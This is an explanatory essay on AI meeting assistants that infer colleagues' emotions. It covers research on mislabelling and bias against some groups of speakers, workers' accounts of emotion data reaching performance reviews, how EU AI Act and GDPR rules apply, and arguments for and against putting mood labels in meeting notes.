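A search like Leah's would usually find something. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10% of the people who weren't frustrated. If Priya attended 40 meetings without once being frustrated, it would mislabel her about four times, and the chance of at least one false label would be over 98%. With an error rate of 1%, the chance would still be about a third. (Both figures assume that errors in different meetings are independent.)

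People misjudge their colleagues without any software. Ben thought Priya was upset, but his impression will fade, and he can revise it. If Priya tells him on the phone that she is just tired, he will probably believe her, while the notes will still describe her as frustrated.

Leah can also judge how far to trust Ben's opinion, because she knows him and knows whether he and Priya get along. The assistant has no history with Priya, so its sentence looks like a neutral record. People may also expect such software to be objective. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) surveyed 188 people about automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many expected objective measurements of their own emotional experiences. Unlike Leah reading about Priya, they could have compared those measurements with what they felt.

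Copying a label makes it look better supported than it is. The label might appear in the meeting notes, in a monthly digest and in an email that quotes the digest. Someone who reads all three could mistake one guess for three observations.

Priya would find the label hard to disprove. She can say she was tired, but she has no record of it, and objecting strongly may make her look frustrated. Leah could ask Ben, who would say Priya had seemed upset to him too. His agreement is weak support for the label, because he and the software both rely on outward signs. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) describes a model that inferred people's emotions from images of them working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers, but only 0.693 to what the people reported feeling. They reported after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap.

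Priya may not know there is anything to disprove. Even if she has the notes, she can't see Leah's question or the assistant's answer. The review contains only Leah's conclusion. Priya can argue that she is positive enough under pressure, but she can't know that the criticism began with one sentence about a meeting in the spring.

Written records are easier to check than memory. If the review linked to the notes, and the notes to the recording, Priya could show Leah what she actually said. A manager's private impression can also be unfair, and nobody can check it that way. But the links help Priya only if she has access to the notes and the recording.

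### Whether readers believe the label

Leah might ignore the emotion word, or it might affect how she interprets everything else she reads about Priya. No published experiment seems to have had people read a machine's emotion label for a colleague they knew and then judge that colleague. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving managers the same meeting notes with and without "Priya was frustrated", then asking how ready she is for promotion.

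*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the closest evidence, from a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first group chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it exaggerated the bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

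A new group then did the task with the network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. People who did the task with no partner changed their answers 4% of the time.

The new group's first answers also shifted, even though they gave these before seeing the network's choice. They picked "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they began working with the network and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. People who worked with human partners showed no such increase. The bias grew less when the researchers presented the network as another person, so part of the network's influence came from people knowing it was an AI.

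If meeting notes have the same effect, a manager who reads "frustrated" every week might start to see frustration in the meetings she does attend. That goes well beyond what the experiment tested. The participants were judging strangers at a glance, while Leah has worked with Priya for years and may dismiss a label that doesn't fit. But the participants had seen the faces they were judging, and Leah has only the notes. Glickman and Sharot also point out that an accurate AI improves people's judgements, so the danger depends on how often the labels are wrong.

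Research on other kinds of software is mixed on whether people show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that did not find it, experts worked on tasks that suited their jobs.

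Leah knows Priya's work and has a stake in judging her correctly, so she should be more careful than a crowdworker. But she would have to open the recording to check the label, and she reads summaries to avoid that. She also has little reason to fear being wrong, because nobody is likely to ask how she knows Priya was frustrated.

### What workers describe

Some workers say emotion data has already affected decisions about people's jobs. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used software to infer emotions. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine such software being added to the monitoring they already had.

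One man worked in a call centre that analysed webcam recordings of its staff. He said a colleague's performance review combined emotion tracking from video with other data and suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied with the job. Managers then began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". A teacher said software analysed her face and voice during online lessons, and her employer used the results to coach teachers and to warn them that they might not be rehired.

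A healthcare aide described a colleague who was pregnant and hadn't told their employer. The employer brought up negative emotions that the software had inferred and complained that she wasn't warm enough with patients. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. The software may have been right about her feelings, in which case better accuracy would not have protected her.

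The software in these cases was monitoring calls, lessons and patient care, not summarizing meetings, and the call-centre worker and the aide were both describing what had happened to someone else. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common such cases are, but according to one worker, emotion data can reach a performance review. Leah's review is an inference from that account and from the law firm Mayer Brown's expectation that companies will use AI summaries to evaluate staff.

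Two other interviewees had no experience of the software, as far as they knew, but imagined its effects. A production supervisor said that people already misread her face as stoic or upset when she was happy, and that wrong inferences were probably her biggest fear. A manager who remembered dismissing a woman without cause thought the data could be useful, and said that in such a situation it would help "build a case". A label used this way doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the manager has already made the decision and needs only written support for it.

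A larger study, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 395 US adults. It combined 289 people from a sample balanced to represent the country with 106 more who were people of colour, belonged to a gender minority or had experienced mental illness. Respondents first rated scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions for apparently helpful purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, then wrote in their own words about any benefits and risks they saw.

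| What respondents wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| They would lose privacy | 50.9% |
| Employers would accept wrong inferences at face value | 36% |
| Employers would make unjust decisions, such as firing people or denying promotions | 33.4% |
| They saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |
| Employers could identify health conditions and give more support | 30.6% |
| The software would add to bias against marginalized groups | 15.9% |
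| They would change how they behaved or felt at work | 7.6% |
| They would refuse, for example by quitting | 3.5% |

These figures count people who raised a point without being asked, so more may have agreed with it. The scenarios implied benefits and mentioned no risks, which may have made the answers more favourable. About 3% thought the software could reduce bias, including a transgender woman looking for work who hoped it would be more objective than employers. Most respondents imagined software that monitored them all day and reported to their employer, which is more intrusive than one adjective in a set of notes. But the fear that employers would believe a wrong inference applies directly to the notes, because Leah believes one.

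A newer survey of nearly 600 people in the United States, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), also found low comfort with emotion AI in all 11 settings it covered, including work. Respondents were somewhat more comfortable with software that detected happiness or surprise. The university describes minorities as less comfortable overall, but also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews.

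### The effort of looking fine

Monitoring can add to emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for inducing or suppressing feelings to show the emotion a job requires. A customer service worker told Roemmich and colleagues that if she didn't sound perky enough, the software prompted her during the call to smile more. She found the monitoring draining.

Workers also control their expressions to keep their feelings private. The teacher whose lessons the software analysed disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know. She worried that her face would show it, so she controlled her expression and lowered her voice.

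This effort is greater for some people than for others. The customer service worker and the healthcare aide, both Black women, described staying positive with racist customers or patients while software monitored their emotions. In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, a disabled respondent expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", which means acting in ways that others expect but that don't come naturally. They expected to mask even when alone in their office, and to be distracted and unproductive as a result. If the masking failed, they thought the software would flag them constantly.

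People manage their expressions in ordinary meetings too, but usually only for those present. When notes describe moods, people also have to consider anyone who might read them later. If Priya expects the notes to call her frustrated, she may soften her objection to Friday or keep it to herself, and the team would lose the warning about the payment tests. Neither study tested this in meetings, but the call-centre worker's account suggests it could happen. He said staff complained about the emotion monitoring only in person, so that their employer would have no digital record of the complaints.

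The labels also become less informative when people manage their expressions. One survey respondent said she would fake a smile to fool the software. If enough people did that, high positivity scores would mainly reflect skill at faking.

### Groups that software has misread more often

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotions than white players. Rhue reported in The Conversation that Face++ scored Black players' faces as twice as angry as white players' on average, and that Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

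Black players might have smiled less in their photographs, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still rated the Black players as angrier. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles widened. The result for ambiguous expressions matters for meetings because people spend much of their time there listening with no clear expression.

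Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study can't measure how often either service was wrong. It does show that the services treated similar smiles differently depending on the player's race. It is also eight years old, so its results don't describe current products.

More recent evidence concerns text, which most meeting summaries rely on. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be out every Friday" marks something habitual. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets, posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, for how many features of the dialect each contained. Annotators labelled the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many dialect features, the researchers used only the labels of African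 American annotators who spoke the dialect.

The four best models all wrongly labelled tweets as angry more than twice as often when the tweets had many dialect features as when they had few. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, made this error in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, made fewer such errors overall, but made them 2.8 times as often in tweets with many dialect features. It also missed joy four times as often in those tweets. A version of GPT-4o-mini with additional training on more diverse texts did only slightly better, wrongly labelling tweets with many dialect features as angry 2.6 times as often.

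Average scores hid these differences. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.70 across the whole sample, and 0.57 and 0.69 on the tweets with many dialect features. A developer who looked only at those figures would conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone. The differences appeared when Dorn and colleagues counted false alarms and misses separately for each emotion.

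Swearing explains part of the result. Some features of the dialect involve profanity without hostility, for example as an intensifier. Profanity affected the labels from the models and from annotators outside the community more than it affected those from the dialect's speakers. For anger, disgust and joy, the models' labels also generally matched the outsiders' more closely than the speakers'. So the models were reproducing a misunderstanding common among people who don't speak the dialect.

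The gap may be smaller in meetings, where people usually swear less. The tweets are old, newer models may do better, and annotators, not the people who wrote the tweets, decided which labels were correct. Only three of the 12 annotators spoke the dialect. But those three generally marked more anger than the others did, so the choice of annotators probably doesn't explain why the models found too much of it. The results are good evidence that a text model can mislabel one group of speakers far more often than another, but they don't show how large the difference would be for a current meeting assistant.

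Speech recognition can add its own errors. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research in which Zoom's automatic captions were significantly less accurate for African American Vernacular English.

Errors that depend on how someone talks also recur, because people talk in much the same way from meeting to meeting. Suppose an assistant wrongly labels Priya frustrated in 10% of her meetings and a colleague with a different dialect frustrated in 25% of his. After 40 meetings, the notes would contain about four false labels for her and ten for him. If Leah compared the notes before writing their reviews, he would seem to have a worse attitude than Priya, and the number of entries would make that seem well documented.

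### Groups that software may misread

There is good reason to expect more errors for some other groups, though there is less direct evidence. People who speak a second language at work pause to find words and may sound blunter than they intend. Irregular pauses were among the cues that led the Qwen models to wrongly label speech as sarcastic, so a colleague searching for an English word could trigger the same mistake. But that test didn't compare native speakers with second-language speakers.

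Cultural differences could also cause errors. A model trained on labels from one country's annotators might mistake a foreign colleague's contemplation for doubt, but the research on faces doesn't show how often that would happen.

Autistic people may look away while they listen, or speak in a flatter voice than others expect. An autistic participant could therefore get a low Engagement score from Read AI while paying close attention. Citing earlier research, Corvite and colleagues describe emotion AI as less accurate for disabled people, women and people of colour, but their own study collected opinions and didn't measure errors. An assistant that reads only the transcript wouldn't misread eye contact, but it could still mistake a short, literal answer for irritation.

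Gender may affect both the label and how readers respond to it. A language model learns from text that contains stereotypes about women and men, so it might call Priya "upset" when it would call a man "firm" for saying the same thing. Readers may share these stereotypes. The manager who wanted emotion data to build a case told Roemmich and colleagues that women need to keep their emotions out of the workplace, and she hoped the software would detect women whose emotions were "over the top". A manager with that view would probably take "Priya was frustrated" more seriously than "Ben was frustrated".

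A developer can measure how much the model contributes to this without knowing what anyone felt. The developer could have the model summarize the release meeting several hundred times with Priya's name and several hundred times with "Peter", changing only the name and pronouns, and count how often "frustrated" appears in each set. Any consistent difference would come from that change. The same method works for dialect if speakers of both varieties agree that two versions of a remark mean the same thing. It is harder to apply to faces and voices, because changing a person's apparent race or accent in a recording may also change their expression or tone.

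## What EU law forbids and what it leaves open

Suppose Priya's company is in Ireland. EU law forbids it from using software to infer from her voice that she is frustrated, but probably allows it to use software to infer this from a transcript of what she said.

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The fullest official guide to it is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). These guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and it could reject any of the Commission's readings.

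### The four conditions

The ban applies only if four conditions are all met. Someone must sell or use an AI system, the system must infer emotions, it must do so in a workplace or educational institution, and the purpose must not be medical or safety-related.

The first condition applies to both the vendor and the employer, which the Act calls the provider and the deployer. The vendor's contract doesn't protect the employer. According to the European Commission, an employer that infers emotions when the terms of use exclude it has still broken the law. Someone who works within the company's procedures doesn't count as a deployer. So if Priya's employer switched on a mood dashboard, the employer would be responsible under the ban, not her manager Leah.

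A footnote in the guidelines suggests that a vendor's system may fall under the ban at the point of sale if it is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, that would cover almost any model that accepts audio. The ban's own wording supports a narrower reading because it refers to AI systems "to infer emotions", which implies a purpose.

The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. The Act's examples include anger, embarrassment, satisfaction and amusement, and the list isn't exhaustive. Vendors can't avoid the ban by renaming the output, because a finding that someone shows an angry attitude also counts. Measuring employees' boredom or motivation counts as well. In schools, the Commission includes students' interest and attention, so an engagement score computed from employees' faces would probably fall under the ban.

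Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so software may conclude from Priya's face that she is tired, but not that she is frustrated. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, says in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that this distinction is narrow, because pain and fatigue also produce expressions that can be mistaken for signs of emotion.

Observing an expression isn't emotion recognition. In the European Commission's example, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but concluding that a presenter is happy is emotion recognition. Likewise, an assistant may report that Priya raised her voice, but the ban applies if it infers from her voice that she was angry.

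The Commission also interprets Article 5(1)(f) as banning only inferences drawn from biometric data, a limit that isn't in the article's text. It takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" as AI for identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and argues that the ban should match the Act's other rules on such systems. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text. An employer's freedom to analyse transcripts for emotions therefore depends on the Commission's interpretation, and a court could remove it by reading the ban literally.

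"Workplace" covers any physical or virtual space where people work, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It doesn't protect customers, so a call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, but not those of its own staff.

A sales call between two companies is harder to classify, because the client's representative is also someone's employee. The ban responds to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and the seller doesn't employ the representative, so analysing the representative's emotions is probably allowed. The software would still have to leave out the salesperson.

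The European Commission also allows call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, as long as HR doesn't see the results and they can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Software that privately told Ben he sounded impatient might qualify, if it analysed only Ben.

The exception for medical and safety purposes is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and safety uses to the protection of life and health. It rules out systems that detect burnout or depression at work, so an employer can't justify a mood score as a wellbeing measure. The exception can cover technology that assists autistic, blind or deaf employees, and a footnote mentions helping people understand their colleagues' emotions. But employers may not reuse the data for any other purpose. If such a device showed an autistic colleague that Priya looked upset,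 the employer couldn't include that label in the meeting notes.

### Four kinds of meeting assistant

The clearest case of a prohibited assistant is one that runs classifiers on faces and voices. One of the European Commission's examples of a prohibited system is AI that monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams from the voice and imagery of video calls. The Commission acknowledges that such systems typically serve to build social awareness and prevent conflict, but still places them under the ban. The ban would therefore apply whether an employer wanted to help Priya or grade her.

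Reporting only the team's mood probably wouldn't avoid the ban. The guidelines exclude crowd-control systems that measure a place's general noise and mood without inferring any individual's emotions, but the hybrid-team example concerns a team's tone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also treat a concert security system as emotion recognition if it screens individuals to assess the audience's mood.

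A vendor might instead split the work between two components, one that counts frowns and a language model that turns "Priya frowned six times" into "Priya was annoyed". The frown count alone would fall outside the ban, but together the components infer an emotion from an expression. In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission assesses such split designs as a whole, and the same reasoning should apply to the ban.

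A language model that turns raw audio directly into notes is harder to classify because it has no separate emotion component. If it writes "Priya sounded frustrated" based on her pitch and pace, which are characteristics of her voice, the ban should apply, but if it relies on her words, the Commission's exclusion for text might apply. Readers of the notes could not tell which it used, and the developer might not know either. Giving the model only a transcript would remove the problem.

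Letting users type any question creates another risk with audio models. If Leah asks how Priya took the news and the model bases its answer on Priya's tone of voice, the employer has arguably used AI to infer an emotion at work. The European Commission counts misuse of a system, foreseeable or not, as use.

An assistant that reads only a transcript probably falls outside the ban. Transcription keeps the words and discards the characteristics of the voice, so the transcript is probably not biometric data. If Ben had spoken Priya's lines, the transcript would be identical apart from the name. Someone could still argue that the transcript is biometric data, because software made it by processing Priya's voice. The European Commission's example of software outside the ban doesn't address this argument, because that software analyses the style or tone of an article a person wrote.

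That reasoning is weaker when a transcript also records how people sounded. The laughter tag in the release meeting came from a sound, and other software may mark sighs, shouting or long pauses. An assistant that read "[sighs]" and concluded that Priya was fed up would be inferring an emotion from her voice, even though it read only text. A cautious developer would remove such tags before the model reads the transcript. Whether the ban covers Read AI's analysis of "verbal cues" in EU meetings depends on the same distinction between voice and words.

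The fourth kind of assistant is a transcription tool with emotion detection as a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum uses almost this example and considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems with a different primary aim. The Commission's position gives some support for exempting such tools. It excludes from the ban systems at stadiums and in medical settings that pick up employees' emotions incidentally, because assessing employees isn't their primary objective. But employers who use those systems must take safeguards to avoid screening staff, whereas a meeting tool analyzes the staff themselves.

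The hybrid-team example also points towards a ban. If a vendor has designed and advertised a sentiment feature that uses voices or faces, calling the product a transcription tool is unlikely to protect it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a tool that was not designed to detect emotions but occasionally writes "frustrated" after processing someone's voice.

### The dispute over intentions

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, for consistency, and so does the Dutch data protection authority. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording excludes intentions, for example when software detects from an employee's face during video calls that they intend to resign.

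If the Forum is right, software could lawfully conclude from Priya's face that she plans to leave, but not that she is unhappy. That would be odd, since the first conclusion could do her more harm. The distinction would also be hard to apply, because software may predict a resignation by first detecting unhappiness in someone's face. But the Forum's reading is closer to the text, and courts may hesitate to extend a ban beyond its wording when it carries heavy fines.

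### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It amends Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but leaves the ban on emotion inference unchanged.

The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act allows under conditions such as human oversight. These systems include emotion recognition outside the ban, such as analysing customers' voices.

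| Rule in the AI Act | Does it require biometric data? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Yes, on the Commission's reading | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for monitoring or evaluating workers | No | 2 December 2027 |

The duty to tell people applies whether the system runs live or afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). An employer that lawfully analyses clients' voices must therefore tell them so, even if it runs the analysis on a recording a week later. The information must reach people by their first exposure to the system. Telling people doesn't make a prohibited use lawful, so a pop-up announcing "this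 meeting analyses emotions" would not protect Priya's employer.

The last row of the table matters most for assistants that read transcripts. The European Commission's draft on high-risk systems, published for consultation in May 2026, includes AI that systematically monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. "Behaviour" can include patterns of interaction with colleagues, and software can qualify without affecting anyone's pay.

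A dashboard like the one Fireflies offers administrators, which shows how negative each teammate's language was, could well meet that description. An ordinary summary that occasionally calls someone frustrated probably wouldn't, because it isn't intended to monitor staff. The draft also excludes some tools that support workers and report only to them. A text-based tool that told Priya her messages sounded abrupt might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if only she saw the result, but might not if it were shown to Leah.

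Developers have until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk requirements. Under the Omnibus, systems already on the market by then must meet them only if their design changes significantly after that date, so some may never have to. This exemption does not cover systems that public authorities use.

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, companies that breach the ban can already be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

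National authorities enforce most of the Act. But the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Google's assistant in Meet appears to fit that description because it runs on Google's own Gemini. A national authority would usually supervise a notetaker company that licenses someone else's model. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, question its staff and act on complaints. Priya probably couldn't prove how the software works, but she wouldn't have to do so before complaining.

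### Rules that also cover text

Data protection law applies whether an assistant infers emotions from people's voices or from their words. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. "Priya was frustrated" is therefore personal data even if a model inferred it from a transcript.

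The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it serves. It also gives people the right to obtain a copy of their data and to have errors corrected. These rights would help Priya, whose annual review ended up including one sentence from a meeting in the spring. She could ask for the meeting notes, and probably also for Leah's question and the assistant's answer if the company had stored them. But she would first have to suspect that these records existed.

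Wording affects how easily Priya could have a sentence about her mood corrected. "Priya was frustrated" is a claim about her, and the employer has little evidence for it if she disagrees. "The assistant rated Priya's remarks as negative" may be harder to have corrected, because it can be an accurate record of what the software did even if the rating was wrong. Adding her objection to the notes might satisfy the employer's legal duty, but it would also draw more attention to her mood, so deleting the sentence would usually serve her better.

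The GDPR also requires employers to process data fairly and on a legal basis. Consent is usually a poor basis at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Employers therefore often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected.

A Hungarian case from 2022 shows how a regulator can apply that test to emotions. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the voices of customers and employees, including for emotion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority found breaches of several GDPR principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority also called for a separate balancing of interests for employees that took their subordinate position into account.

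The authority reached that result while treating the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data under the GDPR. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act and requires that the data can identify someone. A regulator could therefore apply similar reasoning to emotion scores from transcripts, since Priya is in the same subordinate position whether the software analyzes her voice or her words. But the case concerned voices, and a regulator might consider the analysis of words less intrusive.

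The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) goes further for platform workers. It forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers text. For example, a delivery platform could not use software to score its couriers' messages for frustration. The ban might even cover a courier's own statement that they feel stressed, if an automated monitoring system processed it.

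The directive protects people who find work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether or not they are legally employees. It does not cover office staff like Priya. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. They may also give other workers more protection than the AI Act does, and the European Commission notes that collective agreements can do the same. A works council or trade union could therefore negotiate a rule against mood scores from transcripts without waiting for the EU to change the ban.

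The AI Act can also apply to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a New York firm whose assistant writes notes for its Paris office may have to comply. The UK has no equivalent of the ban, but its own version of the GDPR has similar rules on accuracy and fairness. In 2022, the UK's data protection regulator warned organizations about the risks of emotion analysis. In the United States, an Illinois law regulates how companies collect voiceprints but doesn't address the use of software to infer a speaker's mood.

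### Whether the biometric line fits the evidence

Lawmakers justified the ban partly by pointing to the inaccuracy of emotion recognition. Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory introduction, cites its limited reliability, specificity and generalizability, the main weaknesses found in research on faces. If accuracy were the only concern, the ban should also cover text. When researchers checked language models against writers' own accounts, most of the emotions the models named were wrong, and the evidence doesn't show that transcripts are more reliable than voices. The recital's other main concern, discrimination, also applies to text, because text models misread some groups more often than others.

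Intrusiveness explains the line better. Priya chooses her words for her colleagues to hear, but she has less control over her face, and a camera can record it throughout the meeting even if she never speaks. Readers can also check "Priya was frustrated" against the transcript, but they can't easily check a label that a classifier produced from hundreds of video frames.

A ban on inferring emotions from text would also be hard to limit. Email software that suggests a gentler reply to an angry client infers an emotion from text at work, and so does a language model that summarizes a written complaint. Lawmakers could reasonably want to allow both. The Platform Work Directive shows that a rule without the biometric requirement is possible, but such a rule is easier to write for a defined group of companies that manage people through software than for every workplace.

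A narrower rule could bar employers from storing a named worker's inferred emotions or using them in decisions about that person, whatever data the inference came from. That would keep inferred emotions out of Priya's annual review without affecting the email software. Companies can adopt such a rule voluntarily, and some developers already restrict their assistants more than the law requires.

Priya's employer could comply with the current ban, as the Commission interprets it, by turning off all analysis of faces and voices. It could still keep an assistant that reads transcripts, and the notes could call Priya frustrated when she was only tired.

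## Arguments for letting assistants infer emotions, and the replies

EU law probably lets Priya's employer use an assistant that infers feelings from a transcript, so the employer still has to decide whether it should. The best argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. How people feel about a decision affects what the decision means.
2. Readers who missed the meeting can't see how people felt.
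3. An assistant can tell them accurately enough to be useful.
4. People showed their feelings openly in the meeting, so reporting them reveals no secret.
5. Therefore, the summary should say how people felt.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is often true. If Priya said "Fine. Ship it Friday" because Mei had persuaded her, the matter is closed. If Priya was furious, she may refuse to fix the payments on Saturday or start looking for another job. *MeetingCoach* (Samrose, McDuff and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 120 employees of a large technology company, in which 78% called understanding social signals in meetings very important. A critic could reply that reasons matter more than moods, since the payment tests are failing regardless of how anyone feels. But unspoken resentment can still lead someone to resign.

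Premise 2 is true. Even people who attend can miss a colleague's reaction, and 55% of those surveyed found social signals harder to understand online than face to face. But Leah, who missed the meeting, can read Priya's objections in the notes or ask her about them. A defender would answer that Leah won't think to ask unless something prompts her, but a note that "Priya objected twice and Mei overruled her" should be enough. If nobody's words revealed a feeling, an assistant that has only the transcript can't detect it either.

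The defender's best remaining example is a pattern that no single quotation captures, such as answers that get shorter as the meeting goes on. The assistant could describe that pattern without naming a feeling, though readers would probably guess at one.

Premise 3 is the weakest. When researchers compared language models' emotion labels with people's own accounts, most of the labels were wrong. The best defence of the premise is that "accurately enough" depends on the use, since even an unreliable hint might justify a friendly phone call. But the argument's conclusion is about summaries, where a false label does more damage.

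Premise 4 equates what Priya showed with what she felt. Mei and Ben heard her say "I'm sure it'll be great" and drew their own conclusions. *FaceValue* (Park, Tang and Chevalier, 2026) discusses the "illusion of transparency", people's tendency to overestimate how easily others can read their inner states. Priya may think her joke was obvious even though Ben took it for distress. A defender could instead make the weaker claim that the assistant may report the impression an attentive listener would have formed. That would justify a sentence about how Priya came across, but not one about how she felt.

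The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a sentence in the notes is the best way to pass the information on. Asking Priya would take Leah a minute or two and would probably get her a better answer, and Priya could decide how much to tell her. Priya might not be candid with her manager, but then she has chosen not to share the feeling, and putting it in the notes would override that choice.

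### Evidence of benefit

Experiments should be able to show whether knowing colleagues' moods improves meetings. Samrose and colleagues recorded 28 meetings of eight teams and gave participants dashboards of speaking time, questions, nods and facial sentiment. The 23 people who completed the survey mostly agreed that the dashboard would make them more aware of behaviour in meetings (5.45 out of 7), but were less sure that it would make meetings more effective (4.45). They had used the dashboard only once, and the study had no comparison group.

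Sentiment contributed little to those ratings. In an earlier design, participants rated the chart of sentiment over time the least useful feature, at 3.73 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the record of who spoke when. In the final version, interviewees said sentiment stayed mostly neutral, so they seldom had anything to look at. People in the initial survey hadn't wanted sentiment included. They doubted its accuracy, found it intrusive, didn't know what they would do with it, and pointed out that a negative tone doesn't necessarily mean a bad meeting.

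Murali, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled test in *AffectiveSpotlight*. Fourteen presenters each gave three short talks to small online audiences, and 117 people took part in total. In one talk, software scored the audience's expressions and head movements and showed the presenter the most reactive face every 15 seconds. In another, it showed faces chosen at random, and in the third, presenters used the ordinary Microsoft Teams screen.

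Presenters found it easier to see the audience's non-verbal feedback with the reactive faces (5.87 out of 7) than with random faces (4.71) or the ordinary screen (5.00). Their ratings of their own talks were also closer to the audience's. But the audience did not rate the talks any higher. The software showed only 40% of audience members, and one audience member complained that the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny.

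This is the best evidence that detecting expressions can help someone in a meeting, but the software did not label anyone's emotions. Murali and colleagues left out labels so that presenters could interpret the faces themselves and classification errors would matter less. Presenters saw a live face for a few seconds and could respond to it, whereas a reader of meeting notes would see only an emotion label.

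A later trial did show teams an emotion score. *No Pain, No Gain* (Schneider, Vazquez and Gloor, 2024) reports on 28 three-person teams that designed a Mars colony in a computer game. Half the teams saw gauges of their average happiness, how much their emotions varied, and how closely those emotions moved together. Their designs improved slightly more than the other teams' designs. However, a regression found almost no difference between the two groups, and technical problems had forced the researchers to move some teams from one group to the other. The researchers also expected any feedback to help, because people often work harder when they know someone is observing them. They had no group with meaningless gauges to test whether this effect explained the improvement.

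People can also share their moods without inference. Sonderegger, Lalanne and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-supported work in partially distributed and co-located teams*, tested 35 three-person teams, each including an actor who behaved as if in a bad mood. Some teams saw a small cartoon figure for each member, showing the mood that person had reported at the start. Participants in those teams judged one another's feelings more accurately, which is unsurprising because the figures gave them much of the answer. The figures had no overall effect on performance or satisfaction. With the figures, teams on video seemed to make fewer errors and teams in the same room seemed to make more, but this result was only marginally significant.

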